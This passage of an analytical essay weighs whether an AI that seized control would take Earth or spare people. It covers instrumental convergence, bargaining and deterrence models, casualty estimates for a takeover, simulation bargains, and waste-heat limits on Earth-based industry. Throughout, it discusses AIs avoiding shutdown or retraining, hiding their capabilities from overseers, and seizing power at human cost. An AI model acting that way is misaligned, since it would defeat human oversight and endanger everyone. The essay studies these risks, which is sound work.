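In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that AIs often learn somewhat wrong goals in training, but argues that the known cases fall far short of what a catastrophe would require. One AI that learned to open chests with keys, for example, went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad adds that many of the cases involve very simple systems. Misalignment can also be harmless, as it would be in an AI that wanted people to drink slightly too much green tea. Thorstad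 asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it had power and other goals. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an AI could understand human morality perfectly without being motivated by it, and Thorstad's 2024 paper itself treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately.

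Thorstad also criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in a single state permanently, or enter a room with three states. If we randomly assign four different rewards to these four states, the highest will be in the room three times out of four. Turner's group concluded that agents with most reward functions would avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

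Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. The same counting method predicts that most agents will go there. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AIs safe. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. This is a strong objection to the theorem because the theorem's result depends on how someone chose to divide the world into states. The objection doesn't affect the regions model, which derives its conclusion from the agent's indifference and doesn't count possible goals.

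Other critics question what rationality requires. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts it examines don't support the dangerous conclusions. The regions model avoids this problem by giving its agent a score to maximise, but its conclusions then apply only to agents that maximise a score. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational without preserving its goals. This might matter for a project lasting billions of years, but an AI could do fatal damage to Earth long before its goals changed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work, still consider instrumental convergence a serious challenge to the hope that people will align AI.

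### What physics contributes to the argument

The physical limits directly support the premise that the supply of resources is finite, provided that dark energy keeps the universe's expansion accelerating. This premise matters because if an AI could eventually collect an infinite amount, adding Earth would not increase the total, and an AI that cared only about the total would have no use for the planet. If the supply is finite, however large, Earth always adds a little to the total. An AI that wanted its resources soon would have a reason to take Earth whether the supply was finite or infinite.

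We can't learn from astronomy whether an unaligned AI's goals would always benefit from more resources, or whether they give any weight to people. We also can't learn from physics whether the AI could overpower humanity.

The calculations that make Earth worth taking also imply that an AI would gain little by taking it. Even if it delayed five years to spare Earth, it would lose only about a billionth of the resources it could reach. By the third theorem, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would strip Earth only if it gave people less than about a billionth of the weight in its goals. The case for competition therefore requires the premise that people have no weight in those goals to be almost exactly true. It would be true of an AI built to value only paperclips, but it is hard to rule out even that small a concern for people in an AI whose goals came from training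 on human writing and human approval.

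## The case that there is enough for everyone

An AI that did not care about people at all could still leave them alone if it correctly judged that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth. Yudkowsky's point about Arnault refutes the claim that people are safe merely because space is big, but the best case for abundance gives three further reasons why taking Earth might not be worthwhile: machines can use space more easily than people can, wars waste resources and can go wrong, and people and AIs might both benefit from dealing with each other.

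### Why an AI might prefer space

Machines can work without the air and water that people must take with them when they leave Earth, and they tolerate a wider range of temperatures than people do. A solar panel at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 26 times as much sunlight as the same area of Earth does on average, and the difference is larger once clouds and air block some of Earth's sunlight. Launching a kilogram from Earth's surface clear of its gravity takes about 60 million joules, while lifting one off a small asteroid takes almost no energy. Nobody lives on the asteroids or would fight to keep them, so an AI might well choose to build its next factory in space.

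Sceptics reply that mining companies still dig on Earth, even though asteroids hold far more metal than any mine, because the cost of delivering the next tonne matters to them and the size of the deposit hardly does. The comparison is weaker than it looks because these companies' workers, equipment and customers are all on Earth. For an AI with most of its factories in orbit, metal from asteroids would be cheaper to deliver than metal from Earth.

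But, as Soares argues, an AI doesn't have to choose between the asteroids and Earth, so having resources elsewhere that are easier to get mainly affects the order in which it uses them. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, Mercury would last only 31 years, and an AI that kept building would eventually use Earth too. The easier resources give people time, but to keep the planet they would need a way to make it permanently hard to take.

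### A thousand times as much to share

People have less reason to fight over a supply that is about to grow enormously. The engineer Eric Drexler (2024) makes this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* about people, companies and states, not AIs with goals of their own. He imagines two actors dividing a fixed supply, where each can gain only what the other loses. If the supply grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong motive to grab the larger share. If it grows a thousandfold, getting a substantial share matters much more than getting the largest one, and trying to grab more could start a conflict that ruins both.

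Drexler assumes that each doubling of an actor's resources is worth about the same to it. Suppose each actor starts with half of the total, and can either settle for half of the new total or try to seize nine tenths of it, keeping only what it has now if it fails. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 41 per cent. If the total grows a thousandfold, the required chance is 92 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the total grows further. For an actor that values every unit equally, the required chance rises from 29 per cent when the total grows by half, but levels off at about 56 per cent.

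Growth alone is therefore a much weaker reason for peace if an AI has linear returns. Drexler also warns that his argument is about a single decision with a huge change at stake, not a series of small decisions. An AI that gained ground little by little might never face the large choice he describes. He adds that defences can keep everyone secure even when one side owns far more than the others, but leaves the case for this to further work.

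### A sure share against the chance of everything

A war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the standard version of this argument, which James Fearon published in 1995. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies it to people and AIs. In its example, each side has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys a fifth of all resources. Fighting is worth 40 per cent of the original total to each side, so each would prefer any settlement that gave it more than that.

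We can extend the example to an AI with linear returns. Let everything that people and the AI could ever hold be worth 1. In a war, the AI wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing, and the fighting costs it *c* in either case. War is worth *p* − *c* to it, so it prefers a sure share *s* if

s > p − c

In Salib and Goldstein's example, *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. Now suppose that people ask only for Earth, whose share of the total is *e*, and let the AI have the rest. The AI's sure share is 1 − *e*, and it accepts if

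(1 − p) + c > e

The AI makes peace if its chance of defeat plus its losses from fighting is more than Earth is worth to it. The table sets *e* at one billionth, Greenblatt's upper estimate for preserving Earth, for an AI that can reach other galaxies, and at three millionths for an AI that counts only the solar system.

| AI's chance of losing | Cost of fighting | If Earth is a billionth of the total | If Earth is three millionths of the total |
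|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 10% | Peace | Peace |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | Peace | Peace |
| 1 in a million | none | Peace | War |
| 1 in 10 billion | none | War | War |

This is the most persuasive version of the abundance view, because the AI in the table has no concern for people and always values more resources. It still won't risk a universe to gain the last billionth of it unless it is almost certain to win. The deal is possible because most people care far more about Earth than about distant galaxies. They might accept a division that no rival AI would, although humanity would lose nearly all of the cosmic endowment.

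The formula leaves out the risk that people would later build a rival AI, which could matter more to the AI than Earth does.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Under present law, an AI with the wrong goals would face a large risk from people, because the company that owns it would have strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the state would side with the company. The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that this would put people and AIs of roughly human ability in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

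| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if both held back.

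Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against deleting AIs would not reliably change this, because it would benefit AIs only at people's expense, and AIs would expect people to repeal it. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and either side can end the game at any point by attacking. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side also has to trust the other to keep trading. Granting the rights early might help build that trust.

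The model leaves out the possibility that later gains are worth less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just mean more exchanges, but even an endless number might not be enough. If the first exchange is worth 3 and each later one is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3,000. In the model, the winner of a war also gets a fixed prize while trade keeps producing wealth, but a victorious AI could keep producing too. If it could make 4 per round alone, using what it had taken, it would do better by attacking than by trading for 3 per round, no matter how long the trade lasted.

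There is some evidence that commerce discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less interfaith conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. In a separate experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could easily replace the other, whereas an advanced AI might be able to replace people.

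### What comparative advantage leaves out

Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for a long time, even to AIs that are better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by specialising in whatever it gives up least to produce. In the essay on sunlight that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky illustrates this principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Each country wants 30 of each, and Freedonia trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs.

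| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Both countries save time by trading, even though Freedonia is better at making everything. But the example assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and keep their land. If the table showed units of energy instead of hours of work, trade would save Freedonia one unit, while conquest would give it the 50 units that Sylvania lives on. Freedonia would therefore gain more from conquest than from trade if conquest used up fewer than 49 units.

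Yudkowsky's real-world examples are horses, which people could send to glue factories once cars replaced them, and Native Americans, whose land was worth more to Europeans than trade with them. A horse's work always had some value, but sometimes less than the cost of its hay. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

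People could face the same problem. Growing food for one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight, roughly the power that today's computers need to match a human brain, so people can still compete. A computer a thousand times as efficient would need only 10 watts. An AI short of energy would then hire a person only for work that its machines could not do on nearly so little power.

Salib and Goldstein accept this and say that such an AI would seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI that is short of computer chips. If its goal was to find prime numbers, it might hire people to look after its servers so that it could spend all its computing time on primes, and pay them in things it could spare, including energy. People don't need computer chips to survive, so feeding them would not use up what the AI lacked.

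This argument works only while the AI can't turn other resources into chips. The economist Noah Smith, who also expects comparative advantage to preserve well-paid jobs, makes an exception if energy can be converted into computing power. Matter raises the same problem, because an AI with efficient reversible computers might be short mainly of material for hardware, and the planet people live on is made of that material. The hopeful case therefore requires a lasting shortage of something that people don't use or live on, and that the AI can't make from the things they do use or live on.

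### An AI that taxes people

Even an AI strong enough to take everything might profit by taking less. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, disputes the usual view that such an AI would seize whatever was useful. In his example, the AI cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. If it takes all their zinc, they have no reason to make much more, so a patient AI would tax them instead, as a settled ruler does.

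For example, suppose the AI can either take 100 tons of zinc now and only 5 tons in each later year, or collect a tax of 20 tons every year. The tax is better for the AI if it values next year's zinc at more than about 84 per cent of this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. If several AIs were competing, people could also move to whichever took least. And if an AI had only one chance to steal, people could produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance for more, because it couldn't steal what did not yet exist. Thompson concludes that people fare worst only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

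Thompson's argument is strong where people produce something that an AI can't easily get without them. But suppose machines on the same land could make 30 tons a year. The AI would gain by taking the 100 tons and replacing the people, however patient it was. Thompson again appeals to comparative advantage, since the AI might have better uses for its computers than making zinc. Moving away doesn't help either if the AI wants the land, because people can't take it with them. His model assumes that the AI would rather ignore people who produce only enough to live on than steal so little, but they would still be occupying rock and using sunlight.

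### Keeping the bargain

People and an AI could sign a pact not to attack each other, but Salib and Goldstein admit that no court could enforce it, because the winner of a war might leave no courts standing. They therefore rely on many small contracts, each enforceable in court, to give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

That incentive weakens as the AI becomes stronger. Once the AI is almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the offer of everything except Earth stops being better than war. It could accept the offer while it was weak, expand during the peace, and come back for Earth later. People who foresaw this would have reason to attack while they still could. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large and rapid shifts in power can lead to war. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that commitment problems are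 especially likely between people and AIs, and that a settlement is harder still because an AI's abilities are difficult to measure. Mohseni adds that an AI may hide its strength if it expects people to halt a more capable system, whether or not it shares their goals.

Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans lost a war against AIs. Such a system could deter an AI without being reliable. If Earth holds a billionth of the resources an AI could reach, a one-in-a-million chance of ruining all its plans would be enough. But the system would also have to threaten the AI's operations in space, because an AI that already had chip factories there could survive the loss of those on Earth.

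Law might protect people for longer if they could live on what they owned. The economist Robin Hanson argues that a law all parties accept matters most, and that people could then live on retirement income from their property. This would not depend on anyone wanting their labour. The protection would be stronger if AIs needed property law to keep the peace among themselves, but they could respect one another's property and still take people's. European states often recognised one another's colonial claims while taking land from the people who lived there. Mohseni points out that a law that binds a much stronger AI needs an enforcer. If another AI enforces it, that AI's concern for people matters. Otherwise the constraint has to be inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

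### Leverage in a large universe

Mohseni's model gives a simple condition for an indifferent AI to leave people as well off as they were before AI. Let *x* be the share of resources they need for that, *d* the share of its output that the AI would lose without their cooperation, and *g* the share that it would lose in a conflict. It will leave them enough only if

x < d + g

In an enormous universe *x* is tiny, but *d* and *g* are also shares of the AI's total output. If people can supply or destroy only things on Earth, all three shrink together as the AI expands, so a larger universe doesn't make it easier for people to have enough leverage. Their cooperation, plus the damage they could do, must still be worth more to the AI than the resources they keep.

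People could gain bargaining power by threatening to delay an AI's expansion into space. An AI that left for other galaxies five years late would lose about as much as Greenblatt thinks it might give up to preserve Earth. If people could credibly threaten a longer delay, an AI with linear returns to resources would have reason to make a deal with them. They would lose this power once its probes had left, so Mohseni advises securing binding commitments while people can still halt the transition. Even then, the benefits might not go to everyone. If several competing groups could each give the AI what it needed, they would accept less in order to win the deal, so only a group or coalition that controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere would have much bargaining power.

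Mohseni accepts that an AI that doesn't need people might also have no reason to harm them. If it could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs, they would keep what they had. Abundance would protect people in this case only because the AI's wants had a limit. For an AI that always wants more, abundance is a good reason not to start a war it might lose, and a reason to divide the galaxies peacefully with rival AIs of similar strength. But if such an AI is secure, abundance gives it no reason to keep leaving Earth to people who can neither hurt it nor supply anything it lacks.

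## The case that an AI in control would keep people alive

An AI with nothing to fear or gain from people might still spare them because it cared about them slightly. Christiano and Greenblatt think this is likely enough that takeover would not necessarily lead to extinction, though neither finds this comforting. Christiano wrote in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a probability closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

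An AI would give up so small a share of its resources by sparing people that even a very slight motive to spare them could be enough. Greenblatt accepts that an AI with full control and no such motive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of its industrial activity. The dispute is over how likely an AI is to have the motive, and whether the motive would protect people as they are.

### Christiano's exchange with Soares

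A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano argued that most societies would spend far more than that on many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expected an AI's preferences to form messily, as people's do. He thought there were many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't.

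Christiano listed three reasons an AI might kill people that he considered more likely than killing them for their resources out of pure indifference. AIs at war with one another might need to grow fast or seize what people have. A weak AI might kill many people to win, or carry out threats to make people back down. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre.

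Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that was truly indifferent to people. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counted as killing the originals. The two therefore disagreed more about what an AI's concern for people would lead it to do than about whether it would have any. Soares also didn't expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

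### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt quantifies the argument in his Redwood Research post, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures assume that a takeover has happened. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

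He considers three routes to mass death. The AI's industry could make Earth uninhabitable. The AI could want people dead or drastically altered, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training that it formed preferences about them. Or it could kill people to seize or keep power. This is more likely if the AI is weak, and failed attempts could kill many more. But an AI that needed human allies for a while might do better by killing few people.

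| Route | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. If the three routes are independent, the chance of extinction is about 22 per cent; Greenblatt's estimate is 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. These figures imply that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average.

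A very small motive to keep people alive would protect them mainly from industrial expansion, because refraining from killing during a takeover could lose the AI far more than a billionth of what it hoped to gain. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive and, if it did, a 20 per cent chance that the motive would not be enough. That gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this to about 75 per cent because the AI might care much more than the minimum, or might not want to expand quickly.

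The 20 per cent covers three exceptions:

- The AI may be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to make a deal with people.
- Several AIs may be in an industrial race in which none can afford to slow down.
- The AI may never get round to acting on such a minor wish. People and organisations almost never manage to satisfy tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, because arranging it takes too much trouble. Greenblatt thinks an AI already running a vast industrial project might do better.

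The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 per cent chance of at least a slight concern for people. One reader of the post accepted the structure of the argument but could not put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. At 12 per cent, and with an 85 per cent chance that the motive is enough, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity rises from 25 per cent to about 90. Greenblatt does little to defend his figure. He lists the possible motives but says he ran out of time to discuss them in detail. He has also changed his estimates considerably. Under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then revised it to about 20.

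### Concern left over from training

An AI's most direct motive for keeping people alive would come from the human writing it learned from. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this training, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might leave AIs with about as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want the octopuses to die out if saving them took very few resources and carried no risk.

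A commenter under Soares's post proposed that AIs might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would not create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming those that already existed. It could do this without thinking that humans are the best possible use of the matter they occupy, a view few AIs would be likely to hold.

Yudkowsky and Soares are sceptical. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to their book, they argue that people's habit of caring about almost anything they hear of may be a human quirk, related to peer pressure and a tribal past. They mostly expect an AI to lose any such concern once it starts to reflect on its goals and modify itself. Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* adds that human kindness has many particular details because evolution selected for it only indirectly. Those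 details would be different in a very different mind, and the result might not look like kindness to us.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the many accidents that made people kind. If many separate factors each contributed a little, other minds would probably have their own factors favouring kindness, and AI developers also train their systems to behave kindly. Humans are the only minds known to have built an advanced civilisation. One example can't establish that kindness is common, but it is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain that an AI would have none.

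### Motives that come from outside

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it expected to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or for recordings of their brains. Soares accepts that an AI might sell recordings, but it could make them and then let everyone die. The motive also depends on there being aliens close enough to meet. If Hanson and colleagues are right about expanding civilisations, there would be possible buyers, but the AI would not meet them for hundreds of millions of years. Some of those buyers would also have to want humans specifically.

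An AI might also keep people alive because it suspects it is in a simulation. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that if people succeed in aligning a superintelligence, they should later run many simulations of societies about to build one. If a simulated AI seized control but committed itself to leaving people free on Earth, the simulators would give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, it would get at most a computer to run on.

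An AI that had just taken over the real world could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one. If sparing people loses it one planet in reality and gains it ten in a simulation, it should spare them when

10p > 1 − p

This holds whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. But Matolcsi counts only the planet as a loss. If the AI also lost a month of expansion, it would give up about a quarter of a galaxy, and ten planets would be enough only if it was almost certain of being in a simulation. At even odds, the simulators would have to offer more than a quarter of a galaxy, which a civilisation with billions of galaxies could still provide. The AI would also have to commit early, before it became clever enough to tell whether its world was real.

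The third motive is a bargain between worlds that can never communicate. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps branching, so there may be branches in which people solved alignment. People there could set aside some resources for what an AI in our branch wants, provided they had good reason to think it would spare the people here. The AI could predict this and spare people in return. Matolcsi regards this as the simulation proposal in different words.

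Soares doubts that the successful branches could offer enough. If humanity's success required 75 quantum events to turn out differently, each as likely as a coin toss, the successful branches would have only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. That is roughly one divided by the number of stars within reach, so they would struggle to secure even one star for the other branches. Matolcsi replies that the outcome may have been much more open 200 years ago, and that an AI could count the branches from then. Soares adds that the survivors might not know what the AI wanted and might prefer to use their resources for something else. Matolcsi says he would make the trade, but concedes that it gives up several planets to save one, so it is a bad deal for anyone who values every planet equally.

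These three motives are more speculative than concern left by training, but Greenblatt relies on them heavily. While discussing his post with readers, he put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35 per cent. Most of the gap between that and 85 per cent has to come from trade with aliens, simulators or other branches.

### A slight concern and a slight share

Caring slightly about people differs from being willing to spend a small share of all resources on them. The reader who disputed Greenblatt's 85 per cent gave the example of an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, far more than the solar system is worth to it.

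This AI would slow its industry to save people, as the reader inferred, but only for about 20 minutes. If protecting them took longer, it would kill everyone. It would give up as many as eight million stars to keep them alive, but a month's delay loses at least 17 billion, even with the lowest of Ord's estimates for the number within reach. Because the universe is so large, an AI with a fixed amount of concern for people could sacrifice millions of stars for them and still refuse a short delay.

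Greenblatt replies to such objections that he means a different sort of caring, one that would make an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people even after learning how much a billionth was. He thinks this is natural because even people who mostly judge actions by their results would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about how all matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it.

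The small-motive argument therefore requires a particular kind of motive, such as a rule against killing existing people or a habit of setting aside a fixed share of resources for minor concerns. Other concerns would compete for that share, but they might still leave enough to keep people alive. If the AI had a billion minor concerns and gave each an equal part of its resources, each would get a billionth, which is enough for a five-year delay. If it instead gave every block of resources to whichever use it valued most, people could get nothing, even if the AI valued keeping them alive almost as much as the uses it chose.

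### Concern for the wrong thing

An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might not keep people as they are now. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even humans who want to conserve nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI might make similar changes to us, and its other preferences would affect which changes it considered improvements.

They also describe ways in which an AI could misunderstand a simple wish for free people to get what they want:

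- It might grant any wish within some limit on energy, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction.
- It might govern people for ever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began, however much those values chafed as people grew wiser.
- It might count nearly all living things equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.

These are illustrations, not predictions. Christiano replies that an agent that wanted to help others would normally notice if they hated its help, and try something else. An AI that wants to respect people's preferences therefore has a way to correct its mistakes that an AI that only wants humans around lacks. Soares said the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them. Under Greenblatt's definition, changing a person drastically enough would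 still count as death.

The same problem leads Soares to argue that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. The hard part would be giving the AI the right concern at all, and having it survive as the AI became more capable and reflected on its goals. Giving that concern a small weight would be no easier than giving it a large one. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. Only the first would give people a good future with a small share of its resources, and training seems more likely to produce the second.

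A takeover would itself be evidence that alignment had gone badly. Greenblatt's reader argued that if developers knew how to give an AI an undistorted concern for people, they could probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a strong reason not to expect the right concern by design. It is a weaker reason to doubt that concern could arise by accident, since some people are kind to other species even though evolution didn't select for that kindness. The argument also does little to weaken the simulation motive, which only requires the AI to predict what the simulators would reward. Matolcsi compares this to predicting which answers would earn approval during training.

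### The anthill

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, with its example of an anthill that nobody feeds, argues from human behaviour, as Christiano does. Both sides describe people accurately. People do only a few of the countless things that would take little effort, and they choose the ones that happen to catch their attention.

Humanity would be much harder for an AI to overlook than an anthill is for us, because humans would have built it and their writing would fill its training data. People also do more for whole species than for individual animals. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the species under pressure today are mostly those that people would have to give something up to preserve. An AI would therefore probably have some attitude towards humanity, which makes the anthill a poor comparison. But an AI that took an interest in people might still confine them,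 as people who take an interest in ants sometimes keep them in a glass case.

### What survivors would lose

If the small-motive argument is right, the most likely result of a takeover is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of anything beyond what the AIs allot them. They might live very well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that superintelligent AIs would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them. Farm animals suffer because the process that harms them produces something useful, but people would produce nothing the AIs needed. If the AIs wanted people to flourish, they could make very good use of whatever resources they set aside for that purpose.

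People would lose out because they would have so little matter and energy. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so nobody could ever extend their mind to match the AIs in charge. After the stars had burnt out, a small stock of resources would also support fewer people, or support them for less time.

An AI could give up more to keep people alive than those people receive. A month's delay would put some galaxies out of everyone's reach, and the survivors might still get only Earth. An AI that accepted such a delay could also give people 17 billion stars, which would only double its loss. Whether it would do so depends on what it wanted for them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if humanity had ruined all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe, it would be living in a terrarium, but even a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies.

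Permanent disempowerment would also cost humanity far more than waiting would. The essay suggests that humanity could wait and develop superintelligence later, perhaps in as little as 1,000 years. By Ord's figures, waiting 1,000 years would put about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. People who survived a takeover with only Earth would lose almost all of those galaxies.

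An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people could keep them alive, and one willing to give up a thousandth could still keep nearly everything for itself. One critic of the essay considers this outcome fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them, but the larger of those two fractions is a million times the smaller. Even so, survivors would have no way to enforce the arrangement, so their safety would depend on every later generation of AIs keeping the same small concern for them.

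## Why Earth could be scarce before space is opened

An AI that had just taken control could later expand into the solar system, but every factory, power station and chip plant would still be on Earth, where people live. If its industry grew faster than it could move into space, it would compete with people for the planet. In a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher says that if people kept building nuclear power stations, the limit would be heat rather than fuel, because too many stations would boil the oceans.

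### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. Humanity's power use of 2 × 10¹³ watts has little effect today, because it averages only 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives a figure of 2.7 watts per square metre for the greenhouse gases people have added. But Earth absorbs only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and human power use would match that after about 13 doublings.

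A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Suppose industry adds heat equal to a fraction *x* of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and nothing else about the atmosphere changes. The average temperature then rises from its present T₀, about 288 kelvin, by

ΔT = T₀ [ (1 + x)^(1/4) − 1 ]

If *x* is 0.01, the planet's absolute temperature is multiplied by the fourth root of 1.01, about 1.0025, so it warms by 0.7 degrees. If *x* is 1, the temperature is multiplied by the fourth root of 2, about 1.19, and the planet warms by 54 degrees.

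| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's power use | Warming by the formula | Danger, according to Balbi and Lingam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.7°C | |
| 9% | 9 | 6°C | Biodiversity could collapse worldwide |
| 18% | 10 | 12°C | Large areas become too hot for people |
| 72% | 12 | 42°C | Earth starts to lose its water |
| 100% | 12.6 | 54°C | |

Balbi and Lingam regard these figures as underestimates, because heating would also change the atmosphere. When they checked the formula against an earlier climate simulation of heat released in the United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 degrees and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54.

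The last two rows are much too low, because a planet with oceans can radiate only a limited amount of heat. As it warms, water vapour fills the air and blocks infrared from below. Only a high layer of air then radiates to space, and that layer stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground becomes. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) reports two calculations of this limit, 290 and 310 watts per square metre, while Earth now emits 239. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), on planets heated from within by tides, cites a lower estimate of 282 and explains that internal heat counts towards the limit just as absorbed starlight does.

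Industry could therefore reach the limit by adding heat equal to only 18 to 30 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Beyond that limit, the surface would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated and the ground had reached about 1,400 kelvin. The threshold for this runaway is uncertain. Goldblatt and Watson say that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly, and that air like ours can radiate somewhat more than the limit before the runaway begins.

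Boiling the oceans away would take more than a thousand years, even if industry gave off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. People would die much sooner, because that much heat could warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 12 degrees in about half a year.

### Deaths that nobody intends

An AI could kill nearly everyone this way without attacking anyone. Each new power station would warm the planet by too little to measure. Machines can work at temperatures that people can't survive, so the AI would have no reason of its own to stop when people began to die. There would also be little warning, because the first 0.7 degrees is less than people have already caused by burning fossil fuels, and only about four more doublings would bring the warming to 12 degrees.

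An AI that planned to keep its factories on Earth for centuries would have to stop growing there anyway, to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect. By these figures, ignoring the limit on what people could survive would gain it at most one or two more doublings. An AI that treated Earth as a launching site would be more dangerous, because it could go far past both limits and leave before the oceans boiled.

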